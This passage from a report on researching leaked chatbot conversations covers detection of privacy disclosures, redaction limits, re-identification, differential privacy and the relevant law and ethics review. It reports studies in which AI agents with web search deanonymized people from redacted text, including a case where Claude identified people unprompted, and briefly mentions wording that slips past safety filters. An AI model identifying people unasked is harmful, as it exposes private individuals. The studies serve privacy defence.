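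The model flagged 9,623 disclosures in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1 per cent of the total. It rated about three quarters of the disclosures low-risk, typically an isolated detail such as a location, and 247 critical, a level that included passwords and identifiable health records. The share of conversations with a disclosure was 7 per cent for ChatGPT and 37 per cent for Copilot. Copilot's users may share more sensitive material, or the model may have wrongly flagged something common in their conversations.

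Disclosures were more common in long conversations. Of the 2,036 that the software had split, the model flagged 407, or 20 per cent. These contained 1,182 disclosures, of which 709 (60 per cent) came in the last quarter of the user's messages. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less careful as they grow comfortable with a chatbot. They also accept that users may just give background first and specific details later, when the task calls for them. The quarters are based on the number of messages, not their length, so a CV pasted into the last message would produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, someone who checked only the beginning of long transcripts for private information would miss most of it.

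The team ran the model on its own computer, so no outside company received the conversations. The placeholders were inserted before the model processed any text, and the researchers read only 200 conversations, to check the model's output. They shared the details of their data collection with the paper's reviewers but did not publish them, and they promised to delete the data after publication.

They also promised not to publish any conversation, even in redacted form, but an appendix includes excerpts from two. In one, a user describes his health. Placeholders hide the company name and email address in the other, but much of the users' wording is intact, and anyone with another copy of the conversations could search for it.

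### How many disclosures did the model miss?

Three privacy experts labelled the 200 conversations, and the majority decided each case. They found private information in exactly half.

| | Experts found a disclosure | Experts found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the conversation | 69 | 14 |
| Model did not flag it | 31 | 86 |

Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 0.83 (69 out of 83). Recall, the share of real cases that the model found, was 0.69 (69 out of 100).

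The model found 69 per cent of the cases in the sample, but it may have found a different share in the full collection. The 200 conversations were a stratified sample: the team divided the collection into groups and drew from each. The model had flagged 41.5 per cent of the sample but only 8.1 per cent of the collection. The paper does not explain how the team formed the groups or how many conversations it drew from each, and any estimate for the full collection depends heavily on both.

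Suppose the team sampled flagged and unflagged conversations separately. In the sample, 31 of the 117 unflagged conversations (26 per cent) contained a disclosure. At that rate, the 92,211 unflagged conversations in the collection would include about 24,400 missed cases, against about 6,800 correct flags. Recall would be 22 per cent, and almost a third of all the conversations would contain private information.

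Even if the team drew equal numbers of conversations with and without disclosures, the sample must have differed from the full collection in some other way, perhaps by including more borderline cases. If the equal split were the only difference, the model's recall and its 14 per cent false-alarm rate would both carry over to the full collection. The model would then have flagged at least 14,000 of the 100,342 conversations, even if none of them contained anything private, but it flagged 8,131.

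The 8.1 per cent is therefore the rate at which the model flagged disclosures, and nobody knows the true rate. The breakdown by type is also doubtful. Location was the largest category in the full results, but in the sample the model reported location details about twice as often as the experts did, and it missed many personal details such as job titles. If Mollaeefar and colleagues published the size of each group and the number of conversations they drew from it, readers could weight the sample properly.

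### Delete the data or release it?

Yan and colleagues published similar material after redacting it with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, and dropping conversations that were mostly in languages it could not handle well. A second model then checked the redacted text and flagged about 5 per cent of the 1.3 million messages as possibly still containing personal data. The researchers reviewed 50 flagged records by hand, found that only 3.7 per cent of the flags were correct, and concluded that the redaction had been highly effective.

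The check doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that the second model raised many false alarms, but it doesn't measure the personal data that both tools missed. Yan and colleagues report no human check of the roughly 1.24 million unflagged messages. If one in a thousand of those still identified someone, that would be about 1,240 messages.

The release made the work much easier to check and build on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbots' answers, used a version with 129,584 conversations, downloaded in August 2026. Anyone can regrade the same conversations to test the finding that Claude met more of its users' requests than Perplexity did.

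Nobody can do this for *Chatbot Confessions*. Its method and ten invented test conversations are public, so another team could apply the method to different data. But the original links no longer work, and once the data is gone, nobody can work out the model's true recall or why Copilot's rate was so high.

Deletion protects people even from attacks that don't exist yet, because nobody can steal a deleted file or run a better model on it in five years' time. However, it removes only one copy, and some of the same conversations may well be in ShareChat, whose licence forbids attempts to identify users but can't prevent them.

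### How anonymous text identifies people

Redaction is meant to prevent re-identification, which means identifying someone from supposedly anonymous data. In August 2006 the internet company AOL replaced its users' names with numbers and published about 20 million searches by 650,000 people for researchers to use. AOL removed the file within days, but other people had already copied it.

*The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who let the newspaper name her. Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) quotes the newspaper's explanation that reporters traced her through her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular housing development. She also often looked up her friends' illnesses, so a stranger who traced the searches to her might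 have concluded that she had those illnesses herself.

A few common details can be enough to identify someone. Suppose the tenant who asked a chatbot for a letter to her landlord lives in a town of 100,000 people. If one resident in 50 recently lost a job, one in 50 had a breakdown and one in 40 has a relative who guarantees the rent, and the three are unrelated, only one resident is likely to fit all three. A breakdown and a lost job often go together, so a few people might fit, but anyone who knew her would still recognise her.

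The reporters had to follow the clues by hand, but language models can now do much of that work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web access 40 of the AOL search histories, after excluding people who had searched for their own names. The agent identified 10 people whose identities the team could confirm from public evidence. The team had picked histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so most AOL users would be harder to find. But 20 years after the release, these 10 people had become easier to identify even though no more of their searches had been published.

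Recent redacted interviews have also proved vulnerable to re-identification. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and used a model with web search to match six of the interviews to particular publications. Some of these were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

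Some participants had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their employers' rules. When Li alerted Anthropic, it replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A team using leaked transcripts cannot give that answer, because the people in them did not agree to their release.

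Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested a larger group of 338 Hacker News users who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They summarised the users' posts and removed direct identifiers. An AI agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, for one to four dollars per user. People who link to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, so the success rate would be lower for most anonymous users. Wrong identifications are a separate danger, because someone could face questions about a confession that another person wrote.

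Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, give a more realistic rate for ordinary redacted text. They tried to identify the speakers in all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The interviews are about people's work, which often leaves public traces, so the rate may not apply to chatbot conversations. But even 1 per cent of the released version of ShareChat would be almost 1,300 conversations.

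### What redaction leaves behind

If a set of transcripts contains 10,000 pieces of identifying information, a redaction tool that catches 95 per cent of them leaves 500, and the team doesn't know where those are. A tool that catches 99 per cent leaves 100.

Redaction is more likely to miss something in a long transcript, and long transcripts are the ones most needed for research on delusions. If a transcript contains 20 identifying details and the tool has a 95 per cent chance of catching each, independently of the others, it has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of catching all 20. Nearly two thirds of such transcripts would therefore keep at least one identifying detail.

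People can be recognised by their circumstances even if every name is removed. To measure this, Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews using public information about real people, so they knew who each interview described. They then took 143 interviews that at least one AI system had traced to the right person and tested whether various safeguards would have prevented this.

Presidio, the tool that Yan and colleagues used on ShareChat, did little to prevent identification. After redaction, at least one of the 12 AI set-ups still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews, and the average success rate fell only from 75 to 62 per cent. These interviews were already known to be identifiable, so the 85.3 per cent figure doesn't apply to redacted text in general. Presidio had changed less than half a per cent of the characters, because a sentence about someone's role, project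 and dates may identify them without containing a name.

Wen and Li got better results by studying how the attacks had succeeded. They trained a small model to find the phrases that identified people, and deleting those phrases reduced the attacks' average success rate to 35 per cent. In a chatbot transcript, however, the chatbot is often responding to such phrases, like those about the tenant's breakdown and debts.

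A team's own analysis may also identify people by accident. Ko and colleagues built test cases in which an agent received anonymous records and a second source that named people. In one set of 20 cases, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 without being asked. Telling a model not to identify anyone is only a partial safeguard. In 37 per cent of the cases where Wen and Li's systems obeyed such an instruction and withheld the name, they had still found it through web searches. Researchers should therefore disconnect the model from the web, which also stops it from sending a user's private details to a search engine. Some models can recognise people without searching. Three of them identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the 822 invented interviews from what they had learned in training.

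### Publishing only totals

A team can publish only totals, not transcripts, as Anthropic does with Clio. Users may find this more acceptable. Pennekamp and colleagues cite research in which people were much more willing to accept monitoring of depression across a population than assessments of individuals.

But totals can hide rare failures, as Clio's do, and they don't show the order of events. A count of delusional replies in the "Orion Equation" conversation, for instance, would not show that ChatGPT drew the user back in.

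Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a team reports that 12 users of a small app showed signs of psychosis, then corrects the figure to 11 after one user withdraws from the study. Anyone who knows who withdrew can infer that this person was among the 12.

### Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding random noise to published results, so they reveal very little about whether any one person was in the data. The protection depends on a number called ε (epsilon), because adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε). When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so someone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether that person's data was included.

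If each user can change a count by no more than 1, the usual method adds a random number whose average size is 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the published count will typically be wrong by about 10. If 400 users received dangerous advice, the team might report 392 or 411, which is close enough for most purposes. If only three did, it might report 14 or −6, so rare failures can't be distinguished from the added noise.

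Each additional question weakens the protection. Ten counts, each with an ε of 0.1, have a combined ε of 1, which raises the factor from 1.1 to 2.7. A team that wants to explore the data freely will soon have to choose between weaker privacy and noisier answers.

Differential privacy also requires the team to know which conversations belong to the same person. An exposed database usually shows this, but shared links often don't. If one user shared 50 conversations, removing her could change a count by 50, and noise designed for a change of 1 wouldn't protect her. It might not protect the tenant's brother either, because he may also appear in other people's conversations. Differential privacy limits only what the published results reveal, so it can't stop someone who has the leaked file from reading it.

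### Rewriting the conversations

When a research question requires text, a team can have a model rewrite each transcript in different words or with false details, then publish the new version. Wen and Li tested both methods. When they masked names and then paraphrased the interviews, the average identification rate was 46 per cent. False details reduced it to 34 per cent, and no system identified the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some systems attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person.

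False details can also turn good advice into bad advice. If the rewrite moves a tenant to another country, a correct answer about eviction may become wrong, and a reader would blame the chatbot. Paraphrasing can hide failures that depend on exact wording, such as an odd phrase that gets past a safety filter. The rewriting model may also tidy up a user's confused messages, which removes the warning signs the chatbot missed, or refuse to reproduce the most dangerous replies. Researchers can therefore use a rewritten transcript to illustrate a failure, but not to verify that it happened.

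### Letting other researchers in

Under controlled access, one institution keeps the transcripts and lets approved outsiders work with them. Because their interviews are based on real people, Wen and Li won't release them. They plan a similar arrangement, in which other researchers can test models through a hosted service with safeguards against revealing identities.

Controlled access would have suited *Chatbot Confessions* because it would have let another team draw a new random sample of unflagged conversations, have approved experts label them, and calculate how many disclosures the model had missed.

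The institution still has to keep the transcripts, and an intruder could steal them again. It also decides who gets access and which questions they can ask, much as AI companies do with their own records. Researchers who send in a program and receive only the results may overlook failures they didn't think to count, such as a chatbot that answers politely but misunderstands what a frightened user is asking. They could find more of these failures by reading transcripts on the institution's computers, but then more strangers would read the users' conversations.

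## What does the law permit?

Lawmakers wrote hardly any of the relevant rules with leaked chatbot conversations in mind, so researchers have to work out how older laws on hacking, privacy, research and copyright apply. The answer depends on whether they are obtaining a file, holding and analysing it, or publishing from it, so keeping a file can be illegal even if downloading it was lawful.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
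|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining | Illegal if it involves unauthorised access to a computer; disputed for open databases | National hacking laws, plus the GDPR from the moment of collection | Hacking law, plus an offence of obtaining personal data without the operator's consent |
| Holding and analysing | The Common Rule, if federal money pays for the research | Needs a legal basis, and a further ground for health and similar data | Much the same as the EU, plus offences of retaining and re-identifying data |
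| Publishing | Strong free-speech protection, limited by copyright | The GDPR still applies unless the text is anonymous; copyright | Much the same as the EU |

### Obtaining the data

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and take information from it. Logging in with a stolen password clearly breaks the Act, but opening a public web page almost certainly doesn't. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. The following year, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a federal appeals court held that scraping pages open to everyone probably doesn't break the Act. The same reasoning would cover shared chatbot links.

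It is disputed whether the law permits access to exposed databases. A database without a password has no technical barrier, but its operator never meant to let strangers in, and the Supreme Court left open whether a written policy can make access unauthorised. The closest precedent is the prosecution of Andrew Auernheimer, who was involved in collecting about 114,000 iPad users' email addresses from an unprotected AT&T site. A jury convicted him in 2012, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The court did not settle whether the access was unauthorised.

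Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work aimed at finding and fixing flaws. That policy would help someone like Harry, who found the exposed data store at Chat & Ask AI and alerted the developer. It would offer much less protection to a psychologist who copied a million messages from the same store to study delusions, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

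A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish computer intruders who get past a security measure, although countries can pass broader laws. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes knowingly unauthorised access a crime even if the intruder doesn't get past a security measure. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for research.

Hacking law matters less to someone who downloads a file that is already circulating, because she hasn't accessed the victim's computer. But the US Wiretap Act also makes it an offence to use a communication that you know, or have reason to know, was illegally intercepted. Courts generally take interception to mean capturing a message in transit. Prompts stolen as they reached a hosting provider may therefore be riskier to study than old chats stolen from storage.

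Scraping can also breach a website's terms of service, which usually leads to a lawsuit rather than a prosecution. hiQ did well on the hacking claim but later lost on the claim that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2024, however, a California judge held that Meta's terms did not forbid a company from scraping public pages while logged out. A researcher who never created an account is in a better position than one who accepted the terms when signing up.

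### The Common Rule

The Common Rule, the US federal regulations on research with people, applies to research that a participating federal department conducts or funds. Many universities apply it to all their research, but it usually doesn't apply to companies or individuals spending their own money. The current text dates from a revision published in the Federal Register (2017).

The Common Rule protects "human subjects". UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. A team reading leaked chats doesn't interact with anyone, so the people in the chats are human subjects only if the team handles their identifiable private information.

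Information is private if people gave it for a particular purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is. A chat stored with an email address clearly meets both tests. A redacted chat is harder to classify, because AI agents can sometimes identify the people in redacted text.

Even research on identifiable private information may be exempt if it is secondary research, which HHS, the US health department, describes as reusing information that someone collected for another purpose. University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* sets out the exemption. Two of its grounds matter here:

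- The information is publicly available.
- The researcher records it in a way that doesn't readily reveal who the people are, doesn't contact them, and doesn't re-identify them.

The rule doesn't define "publicly available". Read literally, the phrase covers a stolen file that anyone can download. The exemption refers to "identifiable private information" that is publicly available, and leaked conversations can fit that description.

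The purpose of the exemption suggests a narrower reading. *FAQs from Applicants*, an archived page from the US National Institutes of Health about an older version, explains that officials had public sources such as census data in mind. Unlike a census office, a thief has no right to release the data. If posting stolen conversations online were enough to qualify for the exemption, the thief could remove the victims' protection. Boards have still accepted the broader reading, as the exemptions for some Ashley Madison studies show. An exposed database that has since gone offline isn't publicly available on either reading.

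The second ground depends on what the researcher writes down. She might qualify if she reads a chat and records only that the user mentioned suicide and the chatbot gave no crisis line. She probably wouldn't if she kept the full text, because the details could identify the user. She also wouldn't qualify if she replaced names with codes that lead back to people, according to Marshall University's *Guide For Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens*.

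HHS (2018) treats some research on coded data as outside the rule, under limited conditions. Typically, whoever holds the key to the code agrees never to give it to the researchers. Nobody can make such a promise meaningfully about a leaked file, because the original may be available elsewhere.

Research that isn't exempt needs informed consent unless a board waives it. The board must find that:

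1. the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine examinations
2. the team couldn't practicably do the research without the waiver
3. the team couldn't practicably use non-identifiable information instead
4. the waiver won't harm the participants' rights or welfare
5. participants will receive further information afterwards, where appropriate.

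A board also can't waive consent for people who refused a formal request for their broad consent to future research. This rule probably doesn't cover a customer who only switched on a no-retention setting.

### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. It covers teams based in the EU wherever the users live, and can also cover teams elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Unlike the Common Rule, it applies regardless of who funds the research, and it has no general exemption for data that is already public. Downloading, storing, reading and quoting a transcript count as processing personal data.

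In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, issued draft guidance for public consultation. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) lists six signs of genuine research: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to do so. A project that shows all six is treated as research, and one that doesn't has to justify the label. Companies can qualify, as in the example of an AI start-up that studies bias in language models with a university, goes through ethics review and publishes the results.

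Every project also needs a legal basis. Leaked data rarely comes with consent, which leaves two main options. A public university can usually rely on a task in the public interest, provided that EU or national law gives it that task. A private institute can claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the interests of the people in the data. The EDPB would often give research considerable weight in that balance, but it would also consider how well the team protects those people and what they reasonably expected, and few users of a companion app expected a stranger to study their messages.

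The GDPR also presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the purpose for which it was first collected. This is little help to a team with a stolen file, because the reuse must still be lawful and the team can't rely on the thief for a legal basis.

**Special categories.** Information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions gets extra protection, even when a reader can only infer it. A team needs a further legal ground to use such data, which is probably the biggest obstacle to studying leaked chats about delusions or suicide. One ground is that the person "manifestly" made the data public. The EDPB says the person must have intended, by a clear and deliberate act, to show the information to the general public, so researchers should check which settings the platform offered.

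A ChatGPT user who ticked the box allowing a chat to appear in web searches might meet that test, though confusion over the box's wording makes this doubtful. Users who only made a link for a friend almost certainly don't, and victims of a hack never do. One person also can't meet the test for another. If the tenant who asked for help with her rent had deliberately posted a chat that mentioned her brother's depression, using his diagnosis would still need a separate legal ground.

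National law may allow research on sensitive data without consent. Section 27 of Germany's data protection act, for example, allows it if the research is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the individual's. Because such laws vary, a study might be lawful in one EU member state but not in another. Private bodies also need specific legal authority to process data about criminal offences, which could affect a study of users who ask how to make drugs.

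Under Article 89, researchers must protect the people in the data and use anonymous data if it can answer their research question. If it can't, they should replace identifiers with codes where possible, and use directly identifying data only when strictly necessary. The EDPB also suggests ethical oversight and secure computing environments.

### The duty to inform people

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, researchers who get personal data from somewhere other than the person it describes must tell that person, normally within a month. The duty also covers personal data the researchers create. The EDPB's example is a researcher who diagnoses someone with a psychological condition from their data, and a label such as "shows signs of psychosis" on a user's transcript would seem to count.

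Researchers don't have to inform people individually if doing so is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the research. The EDPB wants teams to read these exceptions narrowly. A team has a stronger case for disproportionate effort if the data is old, covers many people or lacks contact details, but it can't claim this exception if it can easily obtain most people's addresses.

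A team can probably use the exception if its leaked transcripts come from anonymous shared links. If they come from an exposed database full of email addresses, the team may have to write to everyone in it, even though such a message could do harm. Teams that use the exception should still publish a notice, for example on a website, but a detailed notice could lead other people to the leaked file.

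### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes would add the law's first definition of scientific research and make it easier to reuse data for research, according to William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. The EU had not adopted them by late November 2026.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The member states rejected that change in the position they agreed in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Redacted transcripts are therefore less likely to fall outside the GDPR than under the Commission's text.

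Wyber (2026) reports in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the European Parliament's two lead negotiators have proposed opposing definitions of research. Marina Kaljurand would limit the term to independent work in the public interest and drop the Commission's sentence allowing commercial aims. Aura Salla would follow the OECD's broader template for research and development. Other members want to exclude AI development and training. Under the narrower proposals, a safety team inside an AI company could lose the use of the research provisions. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, dated 27 November 2026, still describes the negotiations as upcoming.

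### Two British offences

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a broad definition of scientific research to it, covering any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not. But the Data Protection Act 2018 contains two criminal offences that are directly relevant to leaked data.

Section 170 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain, disclose or retain personal data without the consent of the controller, the organisation responsible for it. In a chatbot leak, the controller is usually the operator. A British researcher who downloads a stolen chat database therefore needs a defence. She has one if obtaining the data was justified in the public interest, or if she acted with a view to academic publication and reasonably believed that it was justified in the public interest. How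 far these defences would protect a study of leaked chats remains untested.

Section 171 makes it an offence to re-identify data that a controller has de-identified, without the controller's consent. It could apply to someone who identified people in a redacted release such as ShareChat. Researchers who test whether a redaction works have a defence if they meet several conditions, including notifying the regulator or the controller, within 72 hours where feasible. Both offences are punishable only by a fine.

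### Publishing and copyright

American law gives publishers more freedom than European law does. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had played no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. A chatbot encouraging a user's delusion could well be a public issue, but the user's name and diagnosis hardly are. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board would normally accept directly identifying details in published research only with the person's consent or in certain fields, such as studies of politicians.

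Copyright also limits the use of leaked conversations. Users generally own the copyright in original text they type, such as a long personal account. The chatbot's replies may not be protected by copyright, since the US Copyright Office requires human authorship and doesn't think prompts alone normally supply it. Operators' terms often assign the output to the user, but this gives the user no copyright in unprotected replies.

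In the United States, short quotations and computer analysis may count as fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. EU and British law allow text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but only for people with lawful access to the works. Someone who opens a public page probably has that access, but someone with a hacked database probably doesn't. Releasing whole transcripts is harder to defend than analysing them, because it circulates full copies of other people's writing.

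### Material that is illegal to hold

A good research purpose rarely excuses possession of child sexual abuse images. US law has no research exemption, only a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. British law allows a defence of "legitimate reason", which courts interpret strictly. Researchers cannot check millions of image and video files, such as those in the 302.ai leak, without first possessing them, so a team that downloads an entire store of this kind risks committing a serious crime before it examines any of the contents.

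Laws on sexual text about children differ between countries. Canadian law covers some written sexual material about children, including fiction, so the role plays that UpGuard found on exposed servers could be illegal to keep in Canada. British law on indecent images of children doesn't cover text.

Instructions for violence raise a similar problem. In Britain, it is an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A bomb recipe in a Grok transcript might count as such information. A 2019 amendment made clear that academic research can be a reasonable excuse, but a researcher would still want a written record, made before any police inquiry, of why she had the file.

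### The court order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models. To find out what ChatGPT does with those articles, they asked for 120 million user conversations. National Law Review reports that OpenAI offered 20 million and the publishers agreed, but in October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search that sample for the publishers' works and hand over only the matches.

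Magistrate judge Ona Wang rejected that plan and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that, in her view, OpenAI had failed to explain how users' privacy was at risk. In December, she refused to reconsider.

In its appeal to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the alleged copying, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. Wang had already found, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen, that conversations without any of the publishers' text could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. That defence depends partly on what ChatGPT is for and whether it replaces the originals, which a sample of only suspicious chats couldn't show.

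District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Wang had considered three protections sufficient: reducing the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting how the parties use the material through a protective order (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped calls. Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had voluntarily disclosed their words to OpenAI, whereas people on a tapped line hadn't chosen to disclose theirs to the listener.

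The ruling gives researchers limited support. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* shows that Stein reviewed Wang's decision for clear error. He therefore didn't have to decide how he would have weighed the competing interests himself. Wang was also considering a need for evidence in a lawsuit, where a court can punish a lawyer who misuses the conversations. It can't punish the unknown holders of a leaked file. Removing names is the weakest of her three protections. If someone could identify the user in just 1 per cent of the 20 million conversations, that would be 200,000 conversations.

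The parties are still fighting over the logs. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations and hiding search tools for two years (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denies the accusations (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

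### Lawful use and ethical use

The law often protects someone other than the person whose conversation leaked. Under section 170 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, the relevant consent is the operator's, so a company that had exposed its customers' chats could make it lawful for a researcher to keep them without asking the customers. In the United States, a self-funded researcher could read stolen chats out of curiosity without breaching the Common Rule. In both cases, users could still object that they never agreed.

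Conduct can also be unlawful without being clearly wrong. A European team might find leaked chats in which a popular chatbot encourages suicide, but have no valid ground under the GDPR for keeping the health data in them. Reporting the failure to the developer could save lives, but that wouldn't make it lawful to keep the data. The team would do better to approach a regulator early than to build a private archive.

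Independent researchers have fewer rules to follow in the United States but less protection everywhere. Someone working alone with her own money usually doesn't need a review board's approval there, but she has no university lawyer to consult and may have to pay for her own defence if an operator sues. In Europe she is the data controller, so she is personally responsible for informing the people whose data she holds, securing the file and answering complaints. The GDPR's exemption for household activities won't cover a study she intends to publish.

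She can still qualify as a researcher without a doctorate or a university post, because the EDPB's draft accepts proven experience in the field or supervision by someone qualified. Showing that she meets ethical standards is harder without a board. The EU's strongest copyright exception for text and data mining also covers only research organisations and cultural institutions. A partnership with a university would solve several of these problems, provided the university joins before she downloads anything.

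## How would an ethics review board decide an actual proposal?

An ethics review board can approve a study of leaked conversations, refuse it or ask for changes, but few boards have a rule that determines which to do. When Waldek and colleagues sought approval in Australia to study hacked far-right sites, they found that the national statement on research ethics set nine criteria for waiving consent but did not mention hacked data. Boards therefore rely on general principles, one framework written for leaked data, and the policies of the conferences and journals where the researchers hope to publish.

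### What a board can draw on

Computer security researchers usually start from *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, the main American statement of research ethics, to research on computers and networks, and adds a fourth principle to Belmont's three:

- **Respect for persons.** People take part voluntarily and with informed consent. Researchers also owe respect to people who are not the targets of a study but feel its effects, such as the brother in the tenant's conversation about her rent.
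- **Beneficence.** Researchers work out the likely harms and benefits for everyone affected, then reduce the harms. They weigh the risks to individuals against the benefits to society, not against the benefits to themselves.
- **Justice.** Researchers don't choose people because they are easy to study, and they share the burdens and benefits fairly.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers check which laws apply, explain their methods openly and answer for what they do.

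Dittrich and Kenneally also change the test for whether a project needs ethical scrutiny. American rules base the test on whether the project involves "human subjects", whereas *The Menlo Report* bases it on whether the project could harm people. A board that checks only for human subjects may approve a study of leaked conversations without scrutinizing it. The University of Wolverhampton's guide for reviewers warns of this risk with stolen data.

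Boustead and Herr offer more specific questions, in two stages. To decide whether a project needs review, a board asks whether the data identifies people, whether it could identify them if combined with another dataset or if the leaker releases more, and whether those people expected privacy. Boustead and Herr want boards to be "extraordinarily hesitant" to conclude that leaked private information has become public.

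In the second stage, the board decides whether to approve the project. If the team can't get consent, it has to show that the study adds only minimal risk. The board also considers the quality of the data, because a study that can't produce valid findings has no benefit to set against its risks. Finally, it considers who bears the burden of the research. If people lose their privacy because they used a service with poor security, research on leaks will mainly burden them, and they may gain little from it.

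The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) has issued ethical guidelines since 2002. Version 3.0 extends them to the whole life of a project and to the protection of researchers (AoIR, 2019). Waldek and colleagues report that its only guidance on hacked data is that the subject needs further consideration. They want the association to add Ienca and Vayena's six conditions.

Publication policies matter too, because a venue can reject a paper even after a board has approved the research. These policies differ and often change. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports that the conference USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for 2025 and rejected more than 20 per cent of papers in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. For 2027, USENIX Security only "strongly" encourages one, although it can still reject a paper on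 ethical grounds. The privacy journal PoPETs, by contrast, makes the section compulsory from 2027, according to its *Information for Authors*, and authors must state whether an outside panel reviewed the work.

Two of the policies are directly relevant to leaked conversations. USENIX, in its 2026 guidelines, which it still recommends to authors, counts studying data that users expect to stay private as a possible violation of those users' rights, even if nobody suffers tangible harm. A team therefore can't satisfy reviewers just by showing that its study caused no additional harm. It also can't rely on a board's approval or on similar published work.

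The code of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires anyone who builds a dataset from real people's data to ask for their consent or explain why they couldn't. It also prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this would exclude every study of hacked data, however carefully a board had examined it. It wouldn't necessarily exclude studies of shared links, since these can be exposed without anyone breaking the law.

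### When is leaked data public?

A recent Canadian project shows how much depends on the answer to this question. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) collected about 6.1 million web addresses from security-scanning services, text-sharing sites and the Internet Archive to find out how many opened pages that somebody had meant to keep private. Their software flagged 12,331 possible leaks. The team found 26 working password-reset links, as well as job offers and contracts that a stranger could have altered.

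Before they started, the researchers described the plan to their university's research ethics office. They explained that they wouldn't interact with anyone, bypass access controls or use private systems. The office decided that the project didn't need formal review, because the information was publicly accessible and the work didn't involve human subjects.

Applying Boustead and Herr's questions leads to the opposite answer. Some of the pages showed people's names, email addresses and phone numbers, and those people had presumably expected privacy. The researchers later contacted 30 of the people affected, which they could do only because the data identified them.

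The lack of review may have made little practical difference here. Ramadan and colleagues kept the data on one encrypted disk without cloud backups, inspected only a small sample by hand, never used the reset links and promised to destroy everything afterwards. A full board might have required much the same precautions. But a careless team could have given the same accurate description of its plan and received the same answer.

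Some institutions keep a list of public sources that researchers may use freely. Dittrich and Kenneally suggest that researchers should ask the board about any unlisted source that contains details identifying people, even if anyone can open it.

### Three proposals

The following applications are invented, but each uses a kind of leak that has occurred. The table sets out what each team asks for.

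| | Medical advice | Suicidal users | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
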